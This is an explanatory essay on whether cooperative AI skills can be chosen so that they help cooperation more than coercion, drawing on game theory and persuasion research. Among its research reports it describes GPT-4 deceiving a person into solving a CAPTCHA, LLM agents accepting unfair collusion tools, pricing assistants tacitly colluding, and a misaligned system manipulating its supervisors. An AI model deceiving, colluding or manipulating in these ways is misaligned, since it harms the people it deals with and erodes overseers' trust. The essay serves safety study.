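# Can Cooperative AI Capabilities Be Chosen to Resist Misuse?

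## What was being chosen, and how could it be misused?

Cooperative AI is the study of how people, organisations and AI systems with different goals can reach outcomes that are better for all of them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out the field's agenda. It argued that machine learning had relied too heavily on chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side can gain only what the other loses. In merging traffic, trade and pandemic preparation, the parties can all do better or all do worse, depending on how they deal with one another.

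Cooperative AI is related to AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its user or developer intends. Researchers in Cooperative AI take each party's goals as given and work on how the parties interact. Two AI assistants could each pursue exactly what its owner intends and still fail to reach a deal that both owners would have welcomed.

Dafoe and colleagues also warned that the skills they wanted to build are dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. *Back-fire Risks*, a later course unit from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports the field, extends this warning to essentially every capability that gives a system influence over what others learn, believe or do. If that is right, every useful cooperative skill could do harm, and researchers can at best choose skills that help cooperation more than they help abuse.

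### Four groups of capability

A cooperative capability is a skill that helps agents improve their joint welfare. An agent is any party that makes decisions, whether a person, a firm or a program. Dafoe and colleagues sort these capabilities into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They illustrate all four with self-driving cars, and road traffic can also show how each could go wrong.

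Understanding is the ability to predict what others will do, often by working out what they want and believe, which is called theory of mind. A self-driving car needs this ability to judge whether a pedestrian who is walking fast and looking at a phone has noticed it. The same ability would let the car pick out nervous drivers and cut in front of them every time, because they will brake.

A car that detects debris on the road can warn the cars behind it, which is a simple form of communication. It could also send a false warning to clear the lane. Such warnings are cheap talk, meaning messages that take no effort to send and don't bind anyone, and drivers who have learned to expect false warnings will ignore true ones too.

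A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others have reason to believe will be carried out. It helps when one party's good behaviour depends on trusting another's. Suppose one car wants to cross several busy lanes, and a second car would make room if the first could guarantee that it would keep moving rather than stay in front. A credible commitment gets the first car across while barely delaying the second. But a car whose software provably never gave way would get through every junction first, since everyone else would have to stop.

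Institutions are the rules, norms and organisations that shape how a whole population behaves, such as a congestion charge or the convention about which side of the road to drive on. A well-designed congestion charge can save most drivers time. An operator with the same design skill could set the charge so that its own fleet travelled cheaply at everyone else's expense.

These examples of misuse are hypothetical, but they follow a pattern that Dafoe and colleagues describe. Knowing a target's weaknesses makes it easier to coerce, and the ability to make commitments makes both threats and promises more credible. Learning to make its messages look honest also gives an agent most of the skills it needs to deceive others.

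### Interests that partly agree

In a mixed-motive setting, the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Such settings are common. Two players with two options each can face 144 distinct games, counting only differences in how each player ranks the outcomes, and Dafoe and colleagues note that the vast majority contain some common interest. The best-known mixed-motive game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version below, Ana's payoff comes first in each cell and Ben's second.

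| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ana defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben cooperates, Ana gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Ben defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. She gets more by defecting either way, and Ben faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each. For the two of them, moving from 1 each to 3 each would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off.

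More understanding does not lead Ana and Ben to cooperate, since both already know everything in the table. Talking does not help either, because even if Ana promises to cooperate and Ben believes her, he still prefers the 5 he gets by defecting to the 3 he gets by cooperating. Dafoe and colleagues give the standard remedy, a conditional commitment in which Ana binds herself to cooperate if and only if Ben does. Ben then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so he cooperates.

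The same power also lets Ana take most of the gain. Suppose the payoffs are money, and Ana binds herself to cooperate only if Ben cooperates and pays her 1.5. Ben gets 1.5 if he complies (3 minus the payment) and 1 if he refuses, so he complies and Ana gets 4.5. The basic difficulty in choosing a safe capability is that Ana can make either promise with the same ability to bind herself.

### Coercion, manipulation and collusion

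Ana's second offer is a hard bargain, but it still leaves Ben better off than he would be with no deal. Dafoe and colleagues define coercion, by contrast, as an effort to get something from another party through threats or the use of force. In blackmail, which is one form of coercion, the blackmailer threatens harm and demands payment for not carrying it out. If Ana bound herself to smash Ben's windows unless he paid, he would be paying only to keep what he already had before she turned up. Whether a proposal is a bargain or a threat therefore depends on what would have happened if she had left him alone, and in real disputes people often disagree about that.

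Manipulation is steering another party's choices by deceiving it or exploiting its weaknesses. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) includes a rubric for classifying messages between competing AI agents in business. The rubric counts exploiting a competitor's distress, creating artificial urgency, and applying pressure from a stronger position as manipulation. An agent could exploit distress or apply pressure without writing anything false, so a rule against lying would catch only some manipulation.

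Collusion is cooperation among some parties that harms outsiders, meaning people or agents affected by an agreement to which they are not party. A price-fixing cartel is one example. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes collusion, in which agents work together in ways the rest of society does not want, from miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together, and conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to work together.

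Collusion can look the same as welcome teamwork in the agents' behaviour, and the Cooperative AI Foundation concedes that there is no clear-cut technical distinction between them. The commerce rubric uses a rule of thumb that agents are cooperating when they pool their orders from a supplier and colluding when they coordinate the prices they charge customers. The rule is useful but rough, because buyers who together make up most of a market can seriously harm their suppliers by pooling orders.

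*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents built on twelve models would accept explicitly unfair tools for colluding. Agents sometimes accepted a tool while acknowledging that it was unfair, and how often they did so varied with their objectives and the wording of the offer. The researchers also caution that an agent that refuses a tool labelled unfair may accept the same tool without the label.

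### Three kinds of downside

Dafoe and colleagues divide the possible harms of their own field into three kinds. In one, cooperation works as intended but harms outsiders. Online reputation systems and cryptocurrencies help criminals trust each other. Bidders in an auction can agree to hold the price down, and a country that becomes more cohesive may become more dangerous to its rivals. If Ana and Ben in the Prisoner's Dilemma run competing shops, and "cooperate" means keeping prices high, then moving from 1 each to 3 each is a Pareto improvement for the two shops, but not once their customers are counted, because they pay more.

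Training an AI to cooperate can also teach it coercive skills as a by-product. An agent that has to negotiate with strangers must learn to tell honest messages from deceptive ones and to make its own messages believable, so it can acquire much of the skill of deceiving without being trained to deceive. This downside is the most relevant to choosing capabilities, because some may teach more coercive skill than others.

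The remaining difficulty is that cooperation often depends on punishment or rivalry. Suppose Ana and Ben play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and Ben cooperates until Ana defects, then defects for ever. By defecting, Ana gains 2 in that round (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Cooperating is therefore better for her whenever the chance of a further round is above one half. If Ben could not retaliate, she would do best to defect every time and collect 5 a round. Contracts work in a similar way, since each party accepts a penalty for breach. Dafoe and colleagues add that competition between groups has been a major driver of cooperative skill, so training agents to cooperate may mean training them in teams that fight each other. A developer who removed every capacity to punish or compete could end up with agents that cannot sustain cooperation.

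Even so, Dafoe and colleagues put forward the hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm.

### Who or what causes the harm

How a capability can hurt people is a separate question from whether anyone intends the harm, and these downsides concern only the first. For example, an AI system might be very good at inferring how much the other side in a negotiation can bear.

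A fraudster could use that system to target pensioners. This is misuse in the ordinary sense, where a malicious user gives instructions and the system follows them. Providers can respond by vetting users or training the system to refuse certain requests.

Vetting users and training a system to refuse harmful requests may not be enough if the system has bad goals of its own, because the user may be entirely innocent. It therefore matters to distinguish a system's capabilities, which are what it can do, from its propensities, which are what it tends to do. A system skilled at reading negotiators, for example, could use that skill on the people who supervise it. The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that a misaligned system with strong powers of influence would be much more dangerous than one without them, and concludes that researchers should be very careful about advancing such powers while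 alignment remains unsolved.

Harm can also come from well-meaning use. Two honest shopkeepers might each ask a pricing assistant to improve their margins, and the assistants might settle into not undercutting each other. Customers would then pay more, even though each assistant served its owner and nobody intended a cartel. Dafoe and colleagues cite economists and legal scholars who argue that pricing algorithms may raise the risk of collusion even without explicit communication. Alignment does not rule this out. Nor does it prevent open conflict, since Hammond and colleagues note that AI agents aligned with different actors can still clash if those actors' interests diverge.

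Calling a capability "resistant to misuse" is therefore ambiguous, because a negotiating skill that is useless to fraudsters might still help well-behaved assistants overcharge the public.

### Why the choice of research target matters

The case for choosing carefully rests on differential technology development. In a 2022 paper of that name, Sandbrink, Hobbs, Dafoe and two co-authors argue that governments and funders can reduce risk by influencing the order in which technologies arrive, delaying those that increase a risk and bringing forward those that reduce it. The peer-reviewed version appeared in 2024 as *Risk-sensitive innovation*. Nielsen (2024) traces the term "differential technology development" to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

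The joint paper distinguishes three sorts of technology that reduce risk, and Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development*, which builds on that paper, supplies examples. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does with a coal plant. Defensive technologies limit the damage without changing the risky technology; Sandberg's example is the seat belt. Substitutes, such as solar power, deliver the same benefit with less risk. Timing matters in each case, since a country that gets fast cars decades before seat belts will have more road deaths than one that gets them together. *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, which announced the preprint, notes the merit of defining technology broadly enough to include methods and principles for designing institutions. Cooperative capabilities need the broader definition, since many of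 them are training methods or rules of interaction. "Differential progress" is the broader label for advancing safer or more beneficial capabilities ahead of riskier ones.

The choice of which skill to research matters even if every important capability will be built sooner or later, because a laboratory that works on one skill brings it forward relative to the others. If two skills would both help agents keep their agreements but one is less useful for making threats, the laboratory can develop the safer skill first as a substitute for the other.

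Sandberg acknowledges that the approach works best when a technology has direct effects that people can foresee, and less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and often mixed. Theory of mind looks much more like a general-purpose technology than one with foreseeable effects. The Cooperative AI Foundation likewise says that it is not yet clear what differential development would mean for cooperative AI.

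Dafoe and colleagues framed the task as finding "cooperation-biased" capabilities, which are disproportionately useful for Pareto-improving cooperation as opposed to coercion. This framing left open how to screen the candidates. The term is also comparative, so a cooperation-biased capability can still help people coerce others. For example, if a new skill raises the yearly gains from honest deals by 10 and the yearly takings of extortionists by 4, it is cooperation-biased even though it leaves extortionists better off.

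## How were candidate capabilities screened?

Proponents of cooperative AI never published a formal procedure for screening skills. They proposed tests piecemeal between 2019 and 2022, mostly as questions and examples, and left most of the questions unanswered.

### From a warning to a research aim

In December 2019 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how AI systems might come into conflict, published a research agenda on preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems. In one section, now assigned reading on the Cooperative AI Foundation's course, the group considered how the research itself might do harm. It worried mainly that insights into credible commitment, though meant to prevent harm from threats, might make threats more effective and more likely. It also cautioned against naively applying idealised models of rationality, since critics have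 argued that some uses of formal methods in Cold War strategy did more harm than good.

The group asked which features of greater credibility lead to good outcomes, though it did not rank skills. Its example was that a court will enforce a contract, but a blackmailer can't normally arrange to be locked up if he fails to carry out his threat. Courts therefore already screen commitments by enforcing only some of them. The group wondered how much would change if anyone could make any commitment credible.

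Openness was harder to classify. A country that watches its rival closely may catch it building a doomsday device, which may lead the rival to give up the attempt. But a threat works only if the target knows about it, so openness can also make a dangerous commitment more worthwhile.

A year later, Dafoe and colleagues responded to this worry by looking for cooperation-biased capabilities, and offered a few candidates. They suggested that skill at cheap talk plausibly qualifies, because an agent can ignore a channel that doesn't benefit it. They thought some other aids to communication might favour honesty over deception, including trusted mediators, reputation systems, hardware that can verify observations, and norms against lying. On commitment, they asked whether arrangements that need several parties' agreement, such as legal contracts, are safer than commitments one party can make alone.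 They offered no candidates in the category of understanding.

Dafoe and co-authors made the case for the field to a wider audience in a 2021 commentary in *Nature*. Rohin Shah, who summarised it for the Alignment Newsletter, describes the field as divided by who is cooperating: AI systems with each other, AI systems with people, or people with each other with the help of AI. He was most enthusiastic about helping people cooperate, which he thought had the most room for improvement. This division does not help with screening because the same skill at reading others could appear in all three groups.

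In March 2022 Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin, both affiliated with the Center on Long-Term Risk, proposed that the Cooperative AI Foundation should organise its work around the search for skills that "robustly lead to improvements in social welfare". Their seminar, *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, was part of the foundation's series *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022), in which speakers set out lines of work that many researchers could pursue and the foundation could support. Clifton and Martin argued that a skill, even one central to cooperation, can make an agent perform well among other agents and still reduce social welfare.

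They added that nobody can tell whether the field is making this kind of progress without a rigorous definition of it and a way to measure it, and they presented what they called early-stage work on both. The seminar's public page has an abstract but no slides, recording, or list of qualifying skills.

The Cooperative AI Foundation took up the idea when describing its mission, saying it wanted to support progress on capabilities that raise social welfare "in a wide range of environments", relative to progress on dual-use capabilities, which may not.

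### Four tests

These documents contain or imply four tests, although the researchers did not give them names:

- Comparative test: is the skill disproportionately useful for cooperation rather than coercion?
- Robustness test: does the skill raise welfare across a wide range of environments?
- Ignoring test: can the affected party simply ignore it?
- Consent test: does it work only if everyone involved agrees?

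Dafoe and colleagues state the comparative test explicitly. The robustness test comes from the 2022 seminar and the foundation. The ignoring and consent tests are implicit in Dafoe and colleagues' reasons for favouring cheap talk and contracts. Passing them is evidence that a skill might pass the comparative test, but the paper does not treat them as separate requirements.

The ignoring and consent tests are much easier to apply than the comparative and robustness tests. An engineer can look at how a mechanism works to find out whether a message binds its receiver, or whether a contract takes effect before everyone has signed. The latter two tests require estimates of how much good and harm a skill would do once many people had it, and nobody has such estimates for theory of mind or bargaining skill.

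A capability that passes an easy test may still fail a harder one. For instance, every firm that signs a price-fixing contract consents to it, but the customers who pay the higher price have no say. To catch this, the consent test would have to require outsiders' consent too, and very few ordinary contracts could meet that standard.

The foundation's wording of the robustness test has a separate problem, because it makes passing the test part of the definition of a cooperative capability. Its account of its mission defines cooperative capabilities as those that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments. Dafoe and colleagues count theory of mind as a cooperative capability because agents need it to cooperate, but under the foundation's definition it qualifies only if it passes the test. Advice to favour cooperative capabilities over dual-use ones is then hard to fault, but a laboratory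 cannot use it to choose which skill to work on until someone has measured the effects.

### Where the tests disagree

Reputation systems show how much the result of screening depends on the choice of test. On an online marketplace, buyers rate sellers, and a seller with a good rating stands to lose it by cheating. Dafoe and colleagues therefore describe reputation as a kind of collateral. It works just as well for people selling stolen card numbers. The same paper lists reputation systems both among the tools that may favour honesty and among the mechanisms that help criminals cooperate.

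Suppose a new reputation system is worth +10 in an open market and −4 in a criminal one, counting everyone affected, including the criminals' victims. It passes the comparative test because it does more good than harm, but it would fail a test that required no harm in any setting.

Even the pass depends on a generous reading of the comparative test. Dafoe and colleagues compare cooperation with coercion, and criminals who use ratings to trade with each other are not coercing each other. They are making a Pareto improvement among themselves. Read literally, the test would leave out the −4, because that loss falls on outsiders. Anyone using the test therefore has to decide whether to count harm to outsiders alongside coercion.

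"A wide range of environments" is also looser than "every environment". It can be read as an average. If a share *p* of the markets that adopt the system are open and the rest are criminal, the average effect is 10*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 14*p* − 4. This is positive whenever *p* is above 2/7, so the system would pass even if 70 per cent of its markets were criminal. Averaging is reasonable when the harms are modest and society can recover from them. Requiring a positive effect in every environment would rule out almost everything useful, including translation software, which smugglers can also use.

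The strict reading makes more sense when the possible harm is irreversible and the skill is in constant use. The researcher Andrew Critch illustrated this in 2020 in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. Suppose AI systems perform an operation a million times, and a single failure could be catastrophic. To be just 55 per cent sure that every operation will be safe, one has to be about 99.99994 per cent sure of each, because 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.55. A skill that is harmless in nearly every use could still fail by that standard.

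A skill can also pass the robustness test but fail the comparative test. For example, a negotiating skill might raise the gains from honest deals by 3 in every market and also let extortionists take 5 more from their victims. The victims lose exactly what the extortionists gain, so total welfare rises by 3 everywhere and the skill passes the robustness test. But extortionists gain more from it than honest traders do, so it fails the comparative test. This result depends on adding up everyone's gains and losses regardless of who deserves them. It would also change if victims spent money defending themselves, since that spending would be a loss with no matching gain.

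The comparative test therefore looks better at catching skills that mainly move wealth to bullies, while the robustness test is better at catching skills that harm outsiders. A funder concerned with both kinds of harm would have to apply both tests, and fewer candidates would pass.

### The verdicts

The table gives the researchers' conclusions on the four groups of capability and on punishment, which spans them. The entries for communication, commitment and institutions come from Dafoe and colleagues, the entry for understanding from Clifton and Martin, and the entry for punishment from the Cooperative AI Foundation. "Question only" marks a point that the researchers raised but did not answer.

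| Capability | Misuse feared | Safeguard proposed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Finding a target's weaknesses in order to deceive or manipulate it | None | Dual-use |
| Communication | Making lies believable | Receivers can ignore cheap talk; mediators, reputation systems, verifying hardware and norms against lying | Cheap talk is "plausibly" cooperation-biased; the other tools "may" favour honesty |
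| Commitment | Making threats credible | Mechanisms that need several parties' consent, such as legal contracts | Question only: are these safer than one-sided commitments? |
| Institutions | Promoting obedience, or serving a narrow set of interests | None specific to institutional design | Question only: when does restricting some kinds of cooperation help society? |
| Punishment | Coercion and extortion | None | Dual-use, and harmful or helpful depending on context |

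Cheap talk comes closest to a favourable verdict, but that verdict is qualified with "plausibly". Most of the proposed safeguards are parts of an agent's surroundings, such as a mediator, a contract, a tamper-proof sensor or a norm against lying. They make it easier to trust an agent whatever its skills are. Nobody in these documents named a safer version of the agent's own abilities, such as reading others or knowing when to punish them.

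Understanding can also cause problems without being misused. Dafoe and colleagues point out that agents who are very good at reasoning about each other's beliefs can cooperate less. Suppose Ana and Ben play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly three times, and both know it. In the third round they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. If each knows that the other will reason this way, they have no reason to cooperate in the second round either. If each also knows that the other knows this, they defect in the first round too. They finish with 3 each, when cooperating throughout would have given them 9 each. Players with less insight into each other's reasoning could have failed to reach that conclusion and cooperated for part of the game.

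There is some evidence of a similar effect in people. Dafoe and colleagues cite experiments on public goods games, in which each player decides how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. People may pay in more when they have to decide quickly. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that most people cooperate by intuition, and that further thought leads them to consider defecting. This is only weak evidence about AI systems, but it suggests that understanding would have trouble passing the robustness test even without fraudsters.

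Punishment is hard to classify because cooperation often depends on it, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* notes that a tendency to punish can support cooperation in one context and feed conflict in another. If so, screeners learn little from judging the capability alone and mainly need to know when a system tends to use it. In November 2025, the foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposed breaking cooperative behaviour down into capabilities and propensities, which would give screeners smaller and more precise things to judge than "understanding" or "commitment".

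Others have nominated candidates less formally. In *Cooperative AI*, an introductory essay, an employee of the foundation admits that the standard list of cooperative skills sounded dangerous on first reading. One reader replied by suggesting skill at bargaining rationally in a crisis and safe Pareto improvements, both from the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to agents' bargaining strategies that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The reader was unsure whether developers could teach such strategies late in training or would have to build them in early, alongside a system's values.

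The same reader suggested that an AI trained to be as good as possible at building trust probably could not also be the best liar, because an agent has limited capacity to divide among its abilities. If so, some social skills might be cooperation-biased. This is a guess, and it is in tension with Dafoe and colleagues' warning that agents learn much of the skill of deceiving as a by-product of learning to communicate honestly. Both could be true if honest and dishonest agents share most of their skills and differ only at the highest level.

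### Why there is no scored list

No one appears to have published a scored or ranked list of cooperative capabilities. The foundation's course gives students 20 minutes to think of research problems in cooperative AI that would be robustly good to solve soon, and others that would be better to delay. According to the course, researchers in the field often handle differential progress by considering the risks when they choose a research direction or decide whether to publish. The course advises them to err on the side of caution and consult colleagues who care about safety. This advice is sensible, but it leaves the standard to each researcher's judgement, so two careful people could reach opposite decisions about the same project.

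The closest thing to a scored list is Critch's, which rates whole areas of AI research rather than individual skills. He rated ten areas, each out of 10, on how much contributions to them would help existential safety, meaning the prevention of AI risks comparable to human extinction. Interpretability, which aims to make an AI system's reasoning understandable to people, and accountability each got 8. He also scored the areas' educational value and neglect, and called all the scores "entirely subjective".

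Some of Critch's areas roughly match the groups in the table. Computational social choice, which uses algorithms to turn individual preferences into group decisions, is close to institutional design, and he gave it 7. Preference learning is one form of understanding, and he gave it 1. His reasons differed from those for calling understanding "dual-use". He expected companies to use preference learning to model consumers just well enough to sell them products and advertisements. He also thought progress on it would speed up the release of powerful systems and leave society less time to agree on rules for them. A low score from Critch can therefore mean work is unhelpful or premature, even if no one would misuse it.

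His treatment of multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by trial and error while interacting, comes closer to the worries about cooperative AI. He gave the field a score of 2. He thought the most helpful projects would teach separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, since that could prevent destructive conflicts between fleets of AI systems. But he warned that the same work might help machines collude and shut people out, until machines that cooperate better and faster had replaced them. A literal reading of the comparative test would miss this harm to outsiders.

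Critch's scores also depend on who he thinks will do the work. He gave human-robot interaction a 6, although he had seen research in that area aimed at deceiving people, because he thought his readers were unlikely to contribute to that research. None of the four tests depends on who will develop a skill. A funder can account for this by choosing whom to support, but has little control over who uses a method after publication.

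Neglect also matters, because a funder makes little difference by paying for work that would happen anyway. Critch predicted that multi-agent reinforcement learning would not be neglected by 2030, giving it a neglect score of 0. The foundation employee likewise argues that other developers are already building the skills on the standard list. On that view, the field has less reason to advance those skills and should study them as they emerge and find ways to encourage their beneficial uses.

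## Can skill at understanding and communicating be kept from manipulation?

Nobody proposed a safeguard for understanding, while cheap talk came closest to being judged favourably. The two are hard to separate in practice because a speaker chooses what to say by working out what the listener believes and wants.

### Reading the other side

Suppose Ana is using software to help her sell a used van, for which she would accept £4,000. She uses it to work out from Ben's questions that he needs a van by Monday, that he would pay up to £5,000, and that he wrongly thinks the brakes are new. Because she knows his deadline, she can offer to deliver on Sunday, which costs her £50 and is worth £200 to him, so they have another £150 to share. Knowing his limit lets her hold out for nearly £5,000, which only moves money from him to her. She can also keep quiet about the brakes and sell him a van he would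 have turned down if he had known they weren't new. A developer who made the software worse at spotting Ben's mistake would probably also make it worse at spotting his deadline.

*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) collects evidence that theory of mind helps people both cooperate and compete. People have better theory of mind than other primates and cooperate more, and children become more cooperative as their theory of mind develops. But psychologists have found that children who lead others in bullying have better theory of mind than their followers, their victims, or the children who stand up for the victims. These are only correlations, but the bullying studies make it hard to argue that an agent that understands others will treat them well.

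Theory of mind also varies in depth. "I think that you think" involves two mental states, and "I think that you think that I think" involves three. Street describes a 2022 experiment by De Weerd and colleagues in which software agents scored higher in a negotiation game the deeper they could reason, up to a depth of five. Scammers could exploit this advantage, and people without a good AI assistant could lose out to those with one. Street also cites evidence that most people cannot follow more than five levels, so users might be unable to check the reasoning of a system that goes deeper. Dafoe and colleagues put human ability higher, citing a study in which people managed at least seven levels.

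Deception can require very little understanding of the person being deceived. In Street's example, GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep machines out, by claiming to have a visual impairment. GPT-4 only needed to predict which excuse the person would believe.

Developers could try to hold back theory of mind altogether, but this would also remove a defence. Street points out that a system able to infer a user's malicious intentions might refuse to say which compounds to mix. Holding it back may not be feasible either. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) describes research in which language models did better on theory-of-mind tests after training to follow instructions. The researchers suggested that this training rewards cooperative communication. If they are right, making a chatbot more helpful also strengthens its theory of mind. *A Survey of Theory of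 Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) found that models matched people on some tests but not reliably, though the models it covered are now well out of date.

### The option to ignore cheap talk

Cheap talk is most useful when the speaker has no reason to lie. In an example from Dafoe and colleagues, two hunters get 1 each if they both hunt a stag. A hunter who hunts the stag alone loses 1.2, and one who hunts a hare gets 0. Each may choose the hare for fear that the other will. If one says "stag" and the other believes it, both hunt the stag, and the speaker has no reason to switch to the hare. In such cases, making agents better at communicating their plans helps both of them.

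When the speaker would gain from lying, the case for cheap talk depends on the listener being able to ignore it. Dafoe and colleagues cite research on influence between AI agents in support.

Suppose a deal has a 0.4 probability of being good. A listener who accepts it gains 2 if it is good and loses 2 if it is bad. The speaker earns a commission on every sale, so the speaker always says the deal is good. A listener who believes every message accepts every deal and averages 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4. A listener who ignores the speaker refuses, knowing that the average deal loses money, and gets 0 however eloquent the speaker becomes. Ignoring a blackmailer does not protect the target in the same way, because the blackmailer can still carry out a threat to break the target's windows.

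In practice, some advisers are honest. Suppose a share *q* recommend only good deals, and the rest recommend everything. A listener gains an average of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 per deal by following an honest adviser and loses an average of 0.4 by following one of the others. A listener who follows every recommendation therefore averages 0.8*q* − 0.4(1 − *q*) = 1.2*q* − 0.4 per deal, which is positive when more than a third of advisers are honest.

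A listener who ignores all advisers gives up 0.2 per deal if half of them are honest, and one who trusts them all loses 0.16 per deal if only a fifth are. A dishonest adviser who is good at sounding honest can make a listener believe that half are honest when only a fifth are. The option to ignore cheap talk therefore protects only listeners who can judge how far to trust it.

An AI agent that plays the same game thousands of times can learn from its losses which messages to ignore. Someone choosing a pension or voting in a referendum gets little feedback of that kind.

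### How well do people judge?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments on how strongly AI systems can sway people, in which 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their support for a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI system that was trying to win them over, and then rated their support again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

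The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Shift in support (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
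| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Those who were coached could also practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone. Using only the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues calculated a lead of 6.0 points over the uncoached debaters.

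In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come mainly from volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

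The accuracy results pose the biggest problem for the cheap-talk argument. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how many of the partner's claims were false. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. Listeners like these cannot work out what share of advisers are honest, so they cannot tell when to stop listening. AI's lead was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points).

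This is strong evidence of persuasion but not of manipulation. Some participants may have moved to a better-supported view, and none lost money by believing a false claim about policy. They had also agreed to take part for pay and could not end the chat until the second exchange, whereas people can normally close the window. Talking to someone they already knew might have affected them differently.

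The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, in a follow-up they had not preregistered. After five to ten months, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. The fundraising conversations had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. But fraud can succeed even if the effect fades, because the victim needs to believe the story only until the money is gone.

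It is less clear how much theory of mind adds to this power. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier persuasion experiments and reports conflicting results on tailoring messages to the listener. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that personalisation had only small effects and that supplying facts mattered more. If tailoring adds little, holding back theory of mind would do little to protect people from persuasive chatbots. Limiting the length and speed of messages would do more, but it would also slow down honest advisers and still leave a system about as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

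### Making honesty pay

If listeners are poor judges, designers can instead turn to mediators, reputation systems or verifying hardware, so that speakers do better by being honest.

A mediator helps only if its rules give people a reason to tell it the truth. Suppose a seller would accept £40 and a buyer would pay £60. A mediator that asks for both figures and sets the price halfway between them would choose £50. But a buyer who claims a limit of £50 gets the price down to £45, and the seller is just as tempted to overstate their minimum. If the buyer claims £45 and the seller claims £55, no price fits both claims, and they lose a deal worth £20 between them.

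If a mediator instead sets a price of £50 in advance and asks each side only for a yes or a no, neither has a reason to lie. Economists call a rule with this property incentive-compatible. The rule also keeps both sides' limits private. But some good deals fall through, since a seller who needs £52 will refuse £50 even if the buyer would pay £60. An AI mediator might try to rescue such deals by inferring what each side really wants, but Street warns that people would struggle to assess the results because nobody had stated or recorded those wishes.

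Reputation systems work only if people find out that someone has misled them. The participants in the persuasion experiments felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. They also rated the AI fundraiser as more empathetic than the canvassers and its arguments as stronger. If asked for star ratings, they would probably have favored the most persuasive speaker, accurate or not. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of AI persuasion, adds that AI systems do not have reputational concerns in the way people do. A developer could give a system a lasting rating, but this would deter deception only if the operator could not relaunch the system under a new name.

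Hardware that verifies claims relies much less on the listener's ability to spot a lie. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of tamper-proof recordings from a self-driving car's sensors, which could show what happened in an accident. Such recordings let people prove a claim instead of only asserting it, and when someone has that option, their silence can lead others to different conclusions.

### How proof draws out the truth

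*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises a result that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981. If the informed party can prove any true claim, it ends up voluntarily revealing all its evidence.

Suppose five sellers have vans worth £1,000, £2,000, £3,000, £4,000 and £5,000. Each van has a tamper-proof service log that proves its value, and sellers can choose whether to show it. If nobody does, buyers will pay the average, £3,000. The seller of the best van can get £5,000 by showing the log, so she does. The four remaining vans are worth £2,500 on average, so the seller of the £4,000 van shows his log too. The average then falls to £2,000, so the seller of the £3,000 van does the same. That leaves an average of £1,500, so the seller of the £2,000 van also shows the log. Only the seller of the worst van stays silent, and buyers can infer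 that it is worth £1,000.

Nobody has to force the sellers to be honest, and a persuasive seller gains nothing without a good log. But buyers still need some judgement, because a naive buyer who kept offering £3,000 to silent sellers would overpay for the worst vans.

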